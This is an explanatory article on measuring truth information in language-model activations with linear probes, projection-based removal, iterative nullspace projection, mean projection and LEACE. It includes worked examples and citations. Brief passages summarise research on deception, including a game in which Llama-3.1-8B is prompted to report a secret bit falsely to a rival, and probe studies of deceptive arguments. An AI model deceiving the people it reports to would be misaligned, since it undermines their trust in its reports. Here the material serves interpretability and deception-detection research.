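# Measuring linearly decodable truth information by removing directions and refitting probes

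## Linear probes and the remove-and-refit test

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity holds. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study the layers between a network's input and output. Researchers have since trained probes on large language models to classify sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" as true or false from the model's internal activity alone. For simple facts, these probes make almost no errors.

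To find out how much information about truth the model's activity holds, and whether it lies in one direction or many, researchers often delete whatever the probe relied on, train a second probe on the remainder, and measure the second probe's accuracy. For true and false statements, the results vary widely depending on what exactly the researcher deletes.

### From statements to activation vectors

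A language model splits its input into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so each vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

To study truth, researchers need many such points with known labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of short statements whose truth or falsity is hard to dispute. One set pairs cities with right and wrong countries. Another compares numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which is false), and some repeat an earlier set with "not" added to every sentence. Each statement is labeled 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, regardless of what the model answers.

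The researcher then runs each statement through the model and saves one activation vector for it, usually the one at the closing full stop. Marks and Tegmark chose this position after an experiment with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model a text that ended by placing Chicago in Canada, then replaced its activations, one position at a time, with those from the same text about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the city name shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", as expected, but so did replacing those at the end of the statement. They took this as a sign that the vectors there represent whether the statement as a whole is true.

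The result is a table in which each row holds a few thousand numbers and a label for one statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and hold out 478 for testing. Answering "true" every time scores 50% on an evenly split set, so "chance" here means 50%. This is a good baseline only if the wording doesn't give the answers away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by predicting truth from the wording alone, without activations, and found accuracy close to 50% on most truth datasets.

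### The probe and its direction

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights, and the dot product w·x is the sum of each activation times its weight. A positive score counts as "true". The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression, which turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities on the training statements. Poulis and colleagues train their probes this way, except that they first subtract the average activation vector, which lets them drop b. On the plain city statements, their probes are nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards.

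The probe direction u = w/‖w‖ is w rescaled to length one, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The probe ranks statements by how far their vectors extend along u. Moving a vector at right angles to u does not change its score.

With 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training statements, a probe can fit almost any labelling of its training set, even a random one. Only its score on held-out statements is therefore evidence that truth is linearly decodable.

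Probe directions can also come from methods other than logistic regression. The mean-difference direction, δ, is the average activation vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones, and needs no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark found that probes along δ classify true/false statements about as accurately as logistic regression. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements and searches for a direction along which the two statements get consistent probabilities.

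### Projecting out a direction

To remove a direction is to flatten the data along it. For an activation vector x and a direction u of length one, the formula is

x′ = x − (x·u)u

The dot product x·u is the distance that x extends along u, and the formula subtracts exactly that much of u.

Suppose x = (2, 1) and the probe's weights are w = (3, 4). The length of w is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Then x·u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the part of x that lies along u is (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this leaves x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u, since x′·u = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Rescaling w to length one is essential because using (3, 4) in place of u would give (−28, −39), which has a far larger component along the probe's direction than x had.

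The researcher applies the same u to every statement. In a space of 4,096 dimensions this leaves 4,095 independent directions untouched.

### What counts as information

A probe's score means little without something to compare it to, and the natural comparison is the best guess one could make without seeing the activations. Xu and colleagues built a general definition on this idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They fix a family of allowed predictors and count as information the improvement in prediction that the input makes possible. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, apply it to logistic probes, which gives the definition of linearly decodable information:

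information = loss of the best constant guess − lowest loss any linear probe can reach

The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. When half the statements are true, the best constant guess is 50%, which has a loss of one bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.15 bits, a gain of about 0.85 bits over the constant guess.

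*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) uses the same baseline, the best constant guess, to define a stricter condition. It calls data linearly guarded when no linear predictor can beat that guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error.

Accuracy gives a second version of the definition: the best accuracy with the activations, minus the best accuracy without them. It is easier to read, and most experiments report it, but it can disagree with the loss in both directions. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a probe that gives the correct label a probability only slightly above one half on every example. At 51%, its accuracy is perfect and its gain in loss is about 0.03 bits. (Larger weights would raise its confidence, so this happens mainly when the training recipe penalises large weights.)

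Less obviously, accuracy can also indicate linearly decodable information when the loss indicates none. Suppose the whole representation is a single number. Four true statements have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four false ones have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Calling every positive number "true" gets six of the eight right, which is 75%. Yet the logistic probe with the lowest loss has a weight of zero, because any other weight raises the loss on some statements by more than it lowers it on the rest. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A linear score can still rank cases better than chance on data that are linearly guarded. Any claim that a removal left "nothing" behind should therefore specify the metric used.

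### The test, step by step

1. Fit a probe on the training statements and score it on the held-out ones.
2. Choose a direction, often the probe's own, and project it out of every activation vector, training and held-out alike.
3. Train a new probe from scratch on the edited training vectors, with the same recipe.
4. Score the new probe on the edited held-out vectors and compare the result with chance.

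The leak is the amount by which the new probe still beats chance. He et al., who work on hiding patient attributes in medical-image data, call this comparison "probe-to-chance" and warn that the choice of data matters. Some removal methods force a newly trained probe to exactly 0.5 AUROC on the data used to compute the removal, so a score of 0.5 there is no evidence about new cases. A score on held-out data is evidence about new cases, but only for the probe tested, and another linear probe might still succeed.

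A frozen probe is fitted before the removal and scored afterwards without retraining, while a refitted probe is the new one trained in step 3. If the removed direction is the frozen probe's own, its score on every edited vector is w·x′ + b = b, so it gives all statements the same answer and has 50% accuracy on balanced data. This follows from the algebra whatever the activations contain, so it is not a finding about the model, and scoring the frozen probe again cannot replace step 3.

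Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a two-coordinate example to show the difference between disabling one probe and removing the information about the label. Let y be the label, 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and let the representation hold it twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the first probe uses only the first coordinate. Projecting out its direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The frozen probe is now useless because its coordinate is 0 for every statement, but a refitted probe uses the second coordinate and still classifies every statement correctly.

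The same thing happens in trained networks. Jiang fitted probes on small models that track a running state, such as how deeply the brackets in a sequence are nested, or whether a string of bits has had an odd or even number of ones so far. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a refitted probe scored 1.000 on the bracket task, the same as the original, and 0.988 on the bit task, compared with the original's 0.987. Across 60 training runs, 58 refitted probes scored within 0.02 of the original. Fitting one extra probe is enough to expose the problem and takes little compute.

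Work that predates probes for truth also shows why refitting matters. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary, a second network trained to recover the writer's demographic traits from the classifier's internal representation. By the end of training the adversary was at chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations still did substantially better than chance.

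However, refitting can itself produce a misleadingly low score. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play a game in which it should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, under 15 different system prompts. Using only ally trials, Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit under a reference prompt and froze it, then refitted a probe under each of the other prompts. Under one of these other prompts, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, but on rival trials the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080, far below chance. Jayabahu had removed nothing from the activations. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so a probe fitted only on ally trials can track either one. A low score from a refitted probe is thus weak evidence of missing information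 unless its training and test statements are of the same kind.

### Two removals, two answers

With Jiang's two coordinates, the result of the test depends on which perfectly accurate probe is fitted first. If the first probe had weighted both coordinates equally, so that u = (1, 1)/√2, it would have been just as accurate. But projecting out this direction would have sent every statement to (0, 0), so a refitted probe could have recovered nothing.

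Results on real activations differ in the same way. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed probe directions from activations on deceptive and honest arguments, and found from 20 usable directions in a small model to nearly 100 in larger ones. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a single direction, chosen by a method designed to defeat linear probes, and detection of right and wrong answers fell to chance in all five models they tested.

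The contrast is sharpest when the data stay the same and only the removed direction changes. On true and false answers to standard test questions, projecting out the direction that CCS finds lowers the accuracy of a new CCS probe from 92% to 91%. Projecting out δ instead lowers the accuracy of new probes to about 50%, whether or not they train on labels. Taken alone, the CCS result would suggest that many directions carry the truth of a statement, each nearly as good as the last, while the δ result would suggest that a single direction carries all of it.

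## Iterative nullspace projection step by step

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the remove-and-refit test until a new classifier can no longer predict the concept. The researcher fits a linear classifier, projects out the directions it used, and fits another to what remains. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to remove attributes such as gender and race from representations of text, so that a system that screens job applicants, for example, could not rely on them. Other researchers have since become interested in the number of rounds before the procedure stops, which some interpret as the number of directions that encode a concept.

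The goal of iterative nullspace projection in 2020 was that no linear classifier should predict the attribute more accurately than always guessing the most common label. *LEACE* later defined the goal in terms of loss instead of accuracy.

### The nullspace of a classifier

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors that its weights send to zero:

N(W) = {x : Wx = 0}

For a two-class probe, W is the weight vector w, and the nullspace contains every vector at right angles to w. With the weights (3, 4) from the earlier example, the nullspace is the line through the origin and (4, −3), because 3·4 − 4·3 = 0.

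Projecting a vector onto the nullspace moves it to the nearest point there. For a two-class probe, this is the same operation as projecting out the probe direction, and the earlier result, (0.8, −0.6), is indeed a multiple of (4, −3). As a matrix, the operation is

P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and wwᵀ is the square table of products of all pairs of weights.

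A classifier for k classes has one weight vector per class, stacked as the rows of a matrix W. The nullspace of W contains only the vectors orthogonal to all k rows, so one projection onto it can remove up to k dimensions.

### The algorithm

```
input: training vectors X, labels Z, maximum number of rounds n
P = I
for i = 1 to n:
    fit a linear classifier W_i that predicts Z from the edited vectors PX
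    if W_i does no better on held-out data than the majority guess: stop
    P = projection onto the vectors orthogonal to all rows of W_1, ..., W_i
return P
```

Each classifier trains from scratch on vectors with the directions of all earlier classifiers removed. The output is a single matrix, P, and multiplying any new vector by P removes all of these directions at once.

The stopping rule comes from Ravfogel and colleagues' prose description. Their formal listing instead takes the number of rounds as an input, and their experiments also use fixed numbers of rounds. Later users often apply the rule. For example, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses INLP to look for traces of harmful wording in a set of model scores, and repeats the projection until the classifier no longer beats always guessing the majority class.

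### What the projections add up to

For two-class labels, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each new weight vector is orthogonal to all earlier ones. Their proof assumes a convex loss and training by stochastic gradient descent, starting from zero weights. For a linear classifier, each training step adds a multiple of a training vector to the weights. After the first round, all the training vectors lie in the nullspace of w₁. Since w₂ is a sum of multiples of these vectors, it lies there too, so w₁·w₂ = 0. A penalty on large weights has the same effect, because any component of w₂ along w₁ would increase the penalty without changing any prediction.

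This matters because a sequence of projections is not, in general, a projection. A projection has no further effect when repeated (P² = P). But suppose we project points in a plane onto the horizontal axis and then onto the diagonal. The point (2, 0) goes to (1, 1), and repeating both steps takes it to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.25, 0.25), and so on. When w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal and have length one, this can't happen, because the product simplifies to

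P₂P₁ = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ

The order of the two projections then makes no difference, and applying both again changes nothing. The combined matrix projects onto the intersection of the two nullspaces, the set of vectors to which both classifiers give a score of zero.

For a two-class label, each round removes one dimension, so data that originally fill r dimensions still fill at least r − n after n rounds. Each removal also does limited damage to other information, because it changes the distance between two vectors by no more than the difference between their components along the removed direction. For example, removing a gender direction doesn't change the distance between two word vectors with equal components along it.

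On a computer, multiplying many projection matrices together accumulates rounding errors. The authors avoid this with a formula by the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel. For each classifier they compute Rᵢ, the projection onto its rows (wwᵀ/(wᵀw) in the two-class case), and use the fact that

N(W₁) ∩ … ∩ N(Wₙ) = N(R₁ + … + Rₙ)

Iterative nullspace projection adds up the Rᵢ and projects onto the nullspace of the sum. This works because xᵀRᵢx is the squared length of the part of x that classifier i uses. Squared lengths are never negative, so their sum is zero only when each of them is. The result is a valid projection even when successive classifiers are not quite orthogonal, for instance because training did not start from zero.

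### Removing gender from word vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues' first experiment used GloVe, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text. They kept the 150,000 most common words and measured how far each word's vector extends along the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". They labeled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male-biased and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-biased, and added 7,500 neutral words with almost no component either way. They held out 30% of the words for testing.

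In each round they trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, to tell the three groups apart. At the start, a linear SVM separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, which is within sampling error of the 50% expected from guessing. (A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.)

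The starting score is perfect because a word's component along "he" minus "she" determines its group, so some linear classifier must separate the two groups. In *nullspace projection*, the code release for the experiment, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) urge users not to treat the edited vectors as gender-neutral, partly because the procedure relied on one fairly simple definition of gender association.

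To test whether INLP did well only because it removed so many directions, "Null It Out" compares ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-chosen directions, each the difference between the vectors for a pair such as "woman" and "man", "mother" and "father", or "Mary" and "John". A refitted classifier scored 54.4% after INLP and 80.7% after the hand-chosen directions were removed. The paper takes this as evidence that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think of.

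One of the ten pairs was "she" and "he", which also defined the labels. Evidently, a classifier can still recover a label from other, correlated parts of the vectors after the direction behind that label is removed. In *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, a blog post about the method, Ravfogel and Elazar report that a classifier still reached 98.7% after they removed the he–she, John–Mary and father–mother directions.

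The 2020 paper concluded from results like these that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" span the gender subspace. The larger numbers appear in a second experiment, on 393,423 short biographies of people in 28 professions. The authors ran 100 rounds on word counts, 150 on averaged word vectors, and 300 on vectors from BERT, a Google language model. They do not report the round at which gender became unpredictable. They also trained each classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession, to hide gender within every profession as well as overall. This is harder than hiding gender only overall and could require more rounds.

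The authors also looked up the words closest to each direction in the averaged word vectors. The first direction had pronouns at both ends, and the third had names such as "Mark", "Jon" and "Luke" at its male end. By the fifth, the male end was close to years such as 1935 and 1955, and by the tenth, to the numbers 82, 92 and 91. The authors could not tell whether such directions reflect real differences in how people write about men and women or accidents of the data. If some are accidents, counting every direction overstates how many encode gender.

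### Reading the accuracy curve

An INLP run is usually presented as a curve of the refitted classifier's accuracy after each round. The first drop is the accuracy lost by removing the first classifier's direction. Ravfogel and Elazar report that this removal lowered accuracy on GloVe from 100% to 86%. A smaller drop would have meant that a direction orthogonal to the first did almost as well.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that a label can depend on one hidden number and still be predictable from many coordinates because the coordinates are correlated. A small drop therefore does not show that the representation stores the label several times over.

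The number of rounds it takes for probe accuracy to fall to chance gets more attention. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues reported such counts for deceptive and honest arguments. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted successive orthogonal probes to models trained on video and concluded that an object's direction of motion spans tens of roughly orthogonal components.

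*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) applied the same procedure to a smaller video model, using probes that classify scenes as physically possible or impossible. Accuracy fell to near chance within two or three rounds, which Alam took to mean there were two or three main directions. However, the first probe was only 70.1% accurate and was trained on just 216 videos, so accuracy had little room to fall and a weak remaining signal would have been hard to detect. A low direction count can therefore result from either a poor probe or a compact representation.

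*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reproduced the GloVe experiment and published the whole accuracy curve. With all three groups of words, accuracy was 39.9% after 6 rounds and 34.9% after 12, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With only the two gendered groups, it fell to 50.51% after 14 rounds, where guessing would give 50%. This suggests that almost no linear information about gender was left to remove in more than half of the original 35 rounds.

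Those extra rounds still changed the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that INLP brought the similarities between word vectors closer to human judgments, raising the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489 on one standard test. They suggested that the vectors contain a gender component that people ignore when they compare words. In the rerun, most of the improvement came between rounds 8 and 14, when gender was already nearly unpredictable. Haghighatkhah and colleagues then removed a random direction instead in each round after the eighth, and the correlation still averaged 0.486 over 500 runs, so the improvement was mostly a side effect of removing dimensions.

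### What moves the curve

The stopping threshold has the most obvious effect on the count. On GloVe, stopping when accuracy falls below 55% would end the run by round 10, and stopping below 51% would end it at about round 14, yet the published figure is 35. The blog post's description of this as "35 directions" is also uncertain, because a three-class classifier can remove three dimensions per round, or 105 over the whole run. Some thresholds are not directly related to chance accuracy. *Reason to Rote* (2025), which studies memorization in language models, stops when accuracy falls below 10% and needed at most three rounds.

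The number of rounds needed can depend on the coordinates, even when the information is identical. Jin and colleagues take a signal S and unrelated noise N, both normally distributed, and let the sign of S be the label. If the two coordinates are S and N, one round removes all information about the label. If they are S + N and N, a linear probe can still recover S exactly by subtraction, and a single suitable edit can still remove it, but iterative nullspace projection takes two rounds.

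The penalty on large weights affects how much of the label's variance a new probe could still explain after the first removal. With coordinates S + N and N, the paper's formula gives about 13% without a penalty and about 0.4% with a penalty of weight 10. A researcher who stops when a probe explains less than 10% would therefore count two directions without the penalty and one with it, from the same data.

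Sample size can raise or lower the count. Jin and colleagues tested this with a version of Joseph and colleagues' stopping procedure in which each round predicts the sine and cosine of an angle, then removes the two directions it used. Their artificial data had two signal coordinates and two noise coordinates, either kept separate or mixed as in S + N. They repeated each condition 20 times and allowed at most eight rounds.

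| Number of examples | Average rounds, signal and noise separate | Average rounds, signal and noise mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.95 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 5.75 |

When signal and noise are separate, the correct number of rounds is one. The extra rounds at 500 examples come from estimation error, because removing a slightly wrong direction leaves some signal behind. When signal and noise are mixed, more examples increase the number of rounds, probably because the probes get better at detecting what the first removal missed.

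If each round permanently removed two of the four dimensions, the procedure should not be able to average 5.75 rounds. But these probes were trained with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, and the proof that successive classifiers are orthogonal does not cover Adam. The experiment also multiplied the projections together in sequence instead of using Ben-Israel's formula. About two dimensions of the data remained when the rounds ended.

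The effect of coordinates also appears in a trained network. Jin and colleagues used features from V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, to predict whether a hand in an image is touching something. After ten removals, new probes had an average AUROC of 0.665 on the original features and 0.776 on a reversible mixing of them, even though probes had performed identically on both before any removal. The round count therefore depends on the procedure as well as the representation, and Jin and colleagues ask anyone who reports one to specify the probe's loss, the penalty, the sample and the stopping rule.

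The choice of classifier matters because each round of INLP removes the direction that best predicts the label, which may not be the direction whose removal would hurt the next classifier most. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) treats finding the latter direction as a separate problem and gives a linear regression example in which INLP's solution is not optimal.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues note that when an SVM can separate two classes, only the points on the outside of each class determine its direction. Interior points, usually the large majority, have no influence, and a new classifier may still separate most of them after the projection. When the researchers instead removed the difference between the class means, which depends on every point, a single projection reduced accuracy on the two gendered groups to 50.6%.

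## Why removing the difference of the means is enough

If two classes have the same average vector, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. This general theorem explains why one projection was enough on the GloVe vectors, since projecting out the mean difference makes the two averages equal.

### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues call their method mean projection. Let μ₁ be the average activation vector of the true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones. The mean-difference direction is

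δ = μ₁ − μ₀

The researcher rescales the difference of the means, δ, to length one, u = δ/‖δ‖, and projects u out of every vector. The idea was that a linear classifier struggles to separate two classes with similar distributions, and that the mean is one of the most characteristic values of a distribution.

Projecting every vector in a class projects the class average in the same way. The gap between the new class averages is therefore δ − (δ·u)u, which is zero because δ lies along u.

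An example in *LEACE* has four data points, which we can treat as two true and two false statements with two activations each. The average of the true statements is (0, 1) and the average of the false ones is (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2). Mean projection therefore sets the second activation to zero. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the result of removing the direction of a perfect probe with weights (−1, 1).

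| Label | Original vector | After removing δ | After removing the perfect probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| True | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| False | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| False | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) |

After mean projection, each remaining position holds one true and one false statement, so no classifier of any kind can exceed 50% accuracy. A new probe can still classify three of the four statements correctly after the other removal, for example by labeling only the vector (1.5, 1.5) true.

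### Why equal means leave a linear probe nothing to gain

The central theorem of *LEACE* is that data are linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean. To prove that equal means are sufficient, let s(x) = w·x + b be the score of any linear probe and ℓ(s, y) be any convex loss, where y is the label. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of true and false statements, E an average, and μ the mean shared by both classes.

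average loss = p₁·E[ℓ(s(x), 1) | true] + p₀·E[ℓ(s(x), 0) | false]

≥ p₁·ℓ(E[s(x) | true], 1) + p₀·ℓ(E[s(x) | false], 0)

= p₁·ℓ(w·μ₁ + b, 1) + p₀·ℓ(w·μ₀ + b, 0)

= p₁·ℓ(w·μ + b, 1) + p₀·ℓ(w·μ + b, 0)

The first line splits the average loss into a part for each class. The second replaces every score with the average score of its class. By Jensen's inequality, this can't increase the average loss if the loss is convex. For example, suppose a probe gives two true statements the scores 2 and −2. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.18 and 3.07 bits, which average 1.63. If both had the average score, 0, each loss would be 1 bit.

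The third line follows because the probe is linear, so the average score of a class is the score of its average vector. The fourth uses the assumption that the two means are equal. The result is the loss of a constant guess, which gives every statement the same score, w·μ + b. No linear probe can therefore do better than the best constant guess.

The guarantee may not hold for a nonlinear classifier, because the third line of the proof no longer applies. It may not hold for accuracy either, because the error count is not a convex loss: it jumps when a score crosses the threshold. In the earlier example of eight statements with values such as 1, 1, 1 and −3, both class means are zero, yet a threshold still classifies 75% correctly.

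### Why unequal means always leave something

The converse is that whenever the means differ, some linear probe beats the constant guess. Start from a logistic probe with all its weights at zero and its constant set so that every statement gets the probability p₁. This is the best constant guess. At this point, the direction in weight space that reduces the cross-entropy loss fastest is the covariance between the activations and the label. In a blog post about an eraser related to LEACE, EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, shows that this covariance is a multiple of δ:

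Cov(x, y) = p₁(1 − p₁)δ

The covariance Cov(x, y) is E[xy] − E[x]E[y]. Since y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, this equals p₁(μ₁ − E[x]). The overall average E[x] is p₁μ₁ + (1 − p₁)μ₀, so μ₁ − E[x] = (1 − p₁)δ. The covariance is therefore p₁(1 − p₁)δ, which is δ/4 when half the statements are true.

If δ is not zero, a small step of the weights along δ therefore lowers the loss below that of the constant guess. So three conditions are equivalent: the data are linearly guarded, the class means are equal, and every activation has zero covariance with the label.

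The blog post uses this result to build an edit for cases where the researcher knows the label of every statement. With balanced classes, the edit subtracts δ/2 from the representation of each true statement and adds δ/2 to that of each false one. This makes the means equal without removing any direction. However, because the edit depends on the label, it can introduce new nonlinear information about the label. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

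### Equal on which statements?

The theorem applies to the set of statements used to compute the class means. These means can be equal over a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. Suppose one activation is 1 for true statements about cities and −1 for false ones, and the signs are reversed for statements about numbers. If the dataset contains equally many of each kind, both class means are zero and no linear probe beats a constant guess on the whole dataset, but a probe fitted to either topic alone can use this activation to classify every statement in that topic correctly.

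He and colleagues call such a remainder conditional leakage. They tested for it on 85 pairs of image attributes by erasing one attribute with LEACE and then trying to detect it among images that shared the same value of the other. Conditional leakage persisted in all four vision models they tested. Likewise, truth may still be detectable within individual topics when a truth probe performs at chance on a mixture of them.

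The theorem also complicates the remove-and-refit test. If a researcher computes δ on the training statements, projects it out, and refits a logistic probe on the same statements, the means of the true and false statements are exactly equal. The best weights are therefore zero, and the new probe gives every statement the same score, including the held-out ones. Jin and colleagues point out that chance performance on the held-out statements is then only a check on the algebra. To test whether the removal works on new data, they compute it on one set of examples, fit the new probe on a second, and score the probe on a third.

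### Why only δ will do

Now suppose the researcher projects out some other direction v, also of length one. The gap between the class means becomes

δ′ = δ − (δ·v)v

After v is projected out, the difference between the class means has length ‖δ‖ sin θ, where δ is the original difference and θ is the angle between v and δ. This length is zero only if v is parallel to δ. A single orthogonal projection therefore guards a two-class label only if it removes the direction of δ.

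Even a small error in the direction leaves part of the gap. If v is 10° away from δ, 17% of the gap remains, and at 60°, 87% remains. In the four-statement example, the perfect probe's direction is 45° from δ, which leaves 71%. A new probe's performance depends on both the size of the remaining gap and how widely the statements spread along it, since even a short gap can separate two tight clusters.

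The same reasoning explains why iterative nullspace projection took two rounds on Jin and colleagues' coordinates S + N and N. The perfect probe has weights (1, −1), but N averages zero in both classes, so the means differ only in the first coordinate. Projecting out that coordinate leaves only N, which is unrelated to the label.

Removing several directions leaves only the part of δ that lies outside their span. Iterative nullspace projection therefore achieves exact guardedness only once that span includes δ. This can take many rounds, because each round's classifier is trained to predict as well as possible, not to find δ.

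*LEACE* shows that, for a two-class label, an edit of the form x′ = Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a constant vector, guards the data if and only if Pδ = 0. This condition does not restrict how P treats other directions. Mean projection satisfies it, as does the LEACE eraser, which also minimises the change to the data.

For a refitted probe, the choice between these solutions often makes no difference. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) compares projections that send the same vectors to zero but differ in where they send other vectors. It proves that a linear classifier refitted without a penalty on large weights makes identical predictions after any of these projections, provided that its loss has a single minimum. This is because a reversible linear map connects any two of the edited datasets, and the classifier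 can adjust its weights to undo that map. With a penalty or a frozen probe, the predictions generally differ.

For any data and any two-class label, removing δ is enough to guard the data used to compute it, so the need for only one projection is also not a finding about a particular model. Even a random labelling of the statements has a mean difference, which one projection removes. Jin and colleagues therefore distinguish between cancelling a label's covariance with one edit and showing that a single direction contains all the information in the data about the label.

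### More than two classes

With K classes, the researcher needs to remove at most K − 1 directions to make the class means equal. Subtracting one class's mean from each of the others gives K − 1 differences, and any projection that sends all of these to zero makes the means equal. Fewer directions are enough when some of the differences are linear combinations of others. For example, if three class means lie on a straight line, removing the direction of that line makes them equal.

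Haghighatkhah and colleagues used this approach for their three groups of words, taking the neutral mean minus the female mean and the neutral mean minus the male mean. Two such differences are rarely orthogonal, so projecting out one and then the other generally leaves some of the gap. Recomputing the second difference after the first projection avoids this, because the new difference is orthogonal to the first.

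Making the class means equal removes fewer dimensions than iterative nullspace projection, and the gap grows with the number of classes. *LEACE* reports an experiment on BERT vectors with 18 parts of speech, where making the means equal removed 17 dimensions. In the comparison run, iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, but a new classifier could still predict parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

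Hiding a two-class label within several subgroups also takes more than one direction, because the difference between the means can point a different way in each subgroup. For the biographies in 28 professions, Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed a separate male–female difference for each profession. They then measured the gap between how often a classifier recognised men's and women's professions. On averaged word vectors, the gap fell from 0.172 to 0.092 with mean projection and to 0.103 with 150 rounds of iterative nullspace projection. On BERT vectors, the iterative method reduced the gap further, to 0.065 after 300 rounds, compared with just under 0.09 for mean projection.

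### Every useful probe leans towards δ

The mean difference also constrains the direction of every probe that works. In another blog post, EleutherAI calls a linear probe admissible if its loss is strictly lower than that of the best constant guess. It then proves that every admissible probe has weights w with

w·δ > 0

which means that the angle between w and δ is less than 90°. The theorem assumes a convex loss that never increases when a true statement's score rises or a false statement's score falls. Cross-entropy meets this condition, as does the loss that support vector machines use.

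The proof extends the argument about equal means. The product w·δ is the average score of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Suppose it is zero or negative. Replacing every score with the average of its class can't increase the loss, by Jensen's inequality. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can then only raise the scores of true statements and lower those of false ones, so again the loss can't increase. The resulting constant guess does at least as well as the original probe, so the original probe was not admissible.

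If the class means are equal, δ is zero, so w·δ is zero for every w and no probe can be admissible. This is the earlier theorem for this family of losses.

Conversely, any direction with a positive inner product with δ gives an admissible probe, given a suitable scale and constant. So if the means differ at all, half of all directions contain some linearly decodable information, though most may contain very little. This is still true after a projection that removes only part of δ, because half of the directions in the remaining space have a positive inner product with what is left of δ.

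A positive inner product can still be very small compared with the product of the two vectors' lengths. If we change the coordinates in the example from Jin and colleagues to S + 10N and N, the probe that makes no errors has the weights (1, −10), and its angle to δ is about 84°.

### What "worst-case optimal" means

EleutherAI's post describes δ as "worst-case optimal" for adding a vector to the activations, not for projecting one out. Marks and Tegmark had shifted a language model's true/false answers by adding vectors along δ, and the post gives a theoretical reason why this worked.

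Suppose the model relies on an internal linear score for truth, with unknown weights β. The researcher's labels might not match this score exactly, for example because they reflect human misconceptions. The only assumption is that the score is admissible for those labels. If the researcher adds a multiple a of a direction u to an activation vector, the score changes by a(β·u). The researcher wants a positive a to raise the score, whatever β is.

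Adding δ to the activations raises every admissible score, because β·δ is positive for all of them. No other direction is guaranteed to do this. In the four-statement example, δ points along (0, 1). Weights proportional to (−5, 1) have a positive inner product with δ, so they are admissible at a suitable scale. Moving the activations along (0, 1) raises the score, but moving them along (0.6, 0.8), only 37° away, changes it by an amount proportional to −5 × 0.6 + 0.8 = −2.2, which moves the score towards "false".

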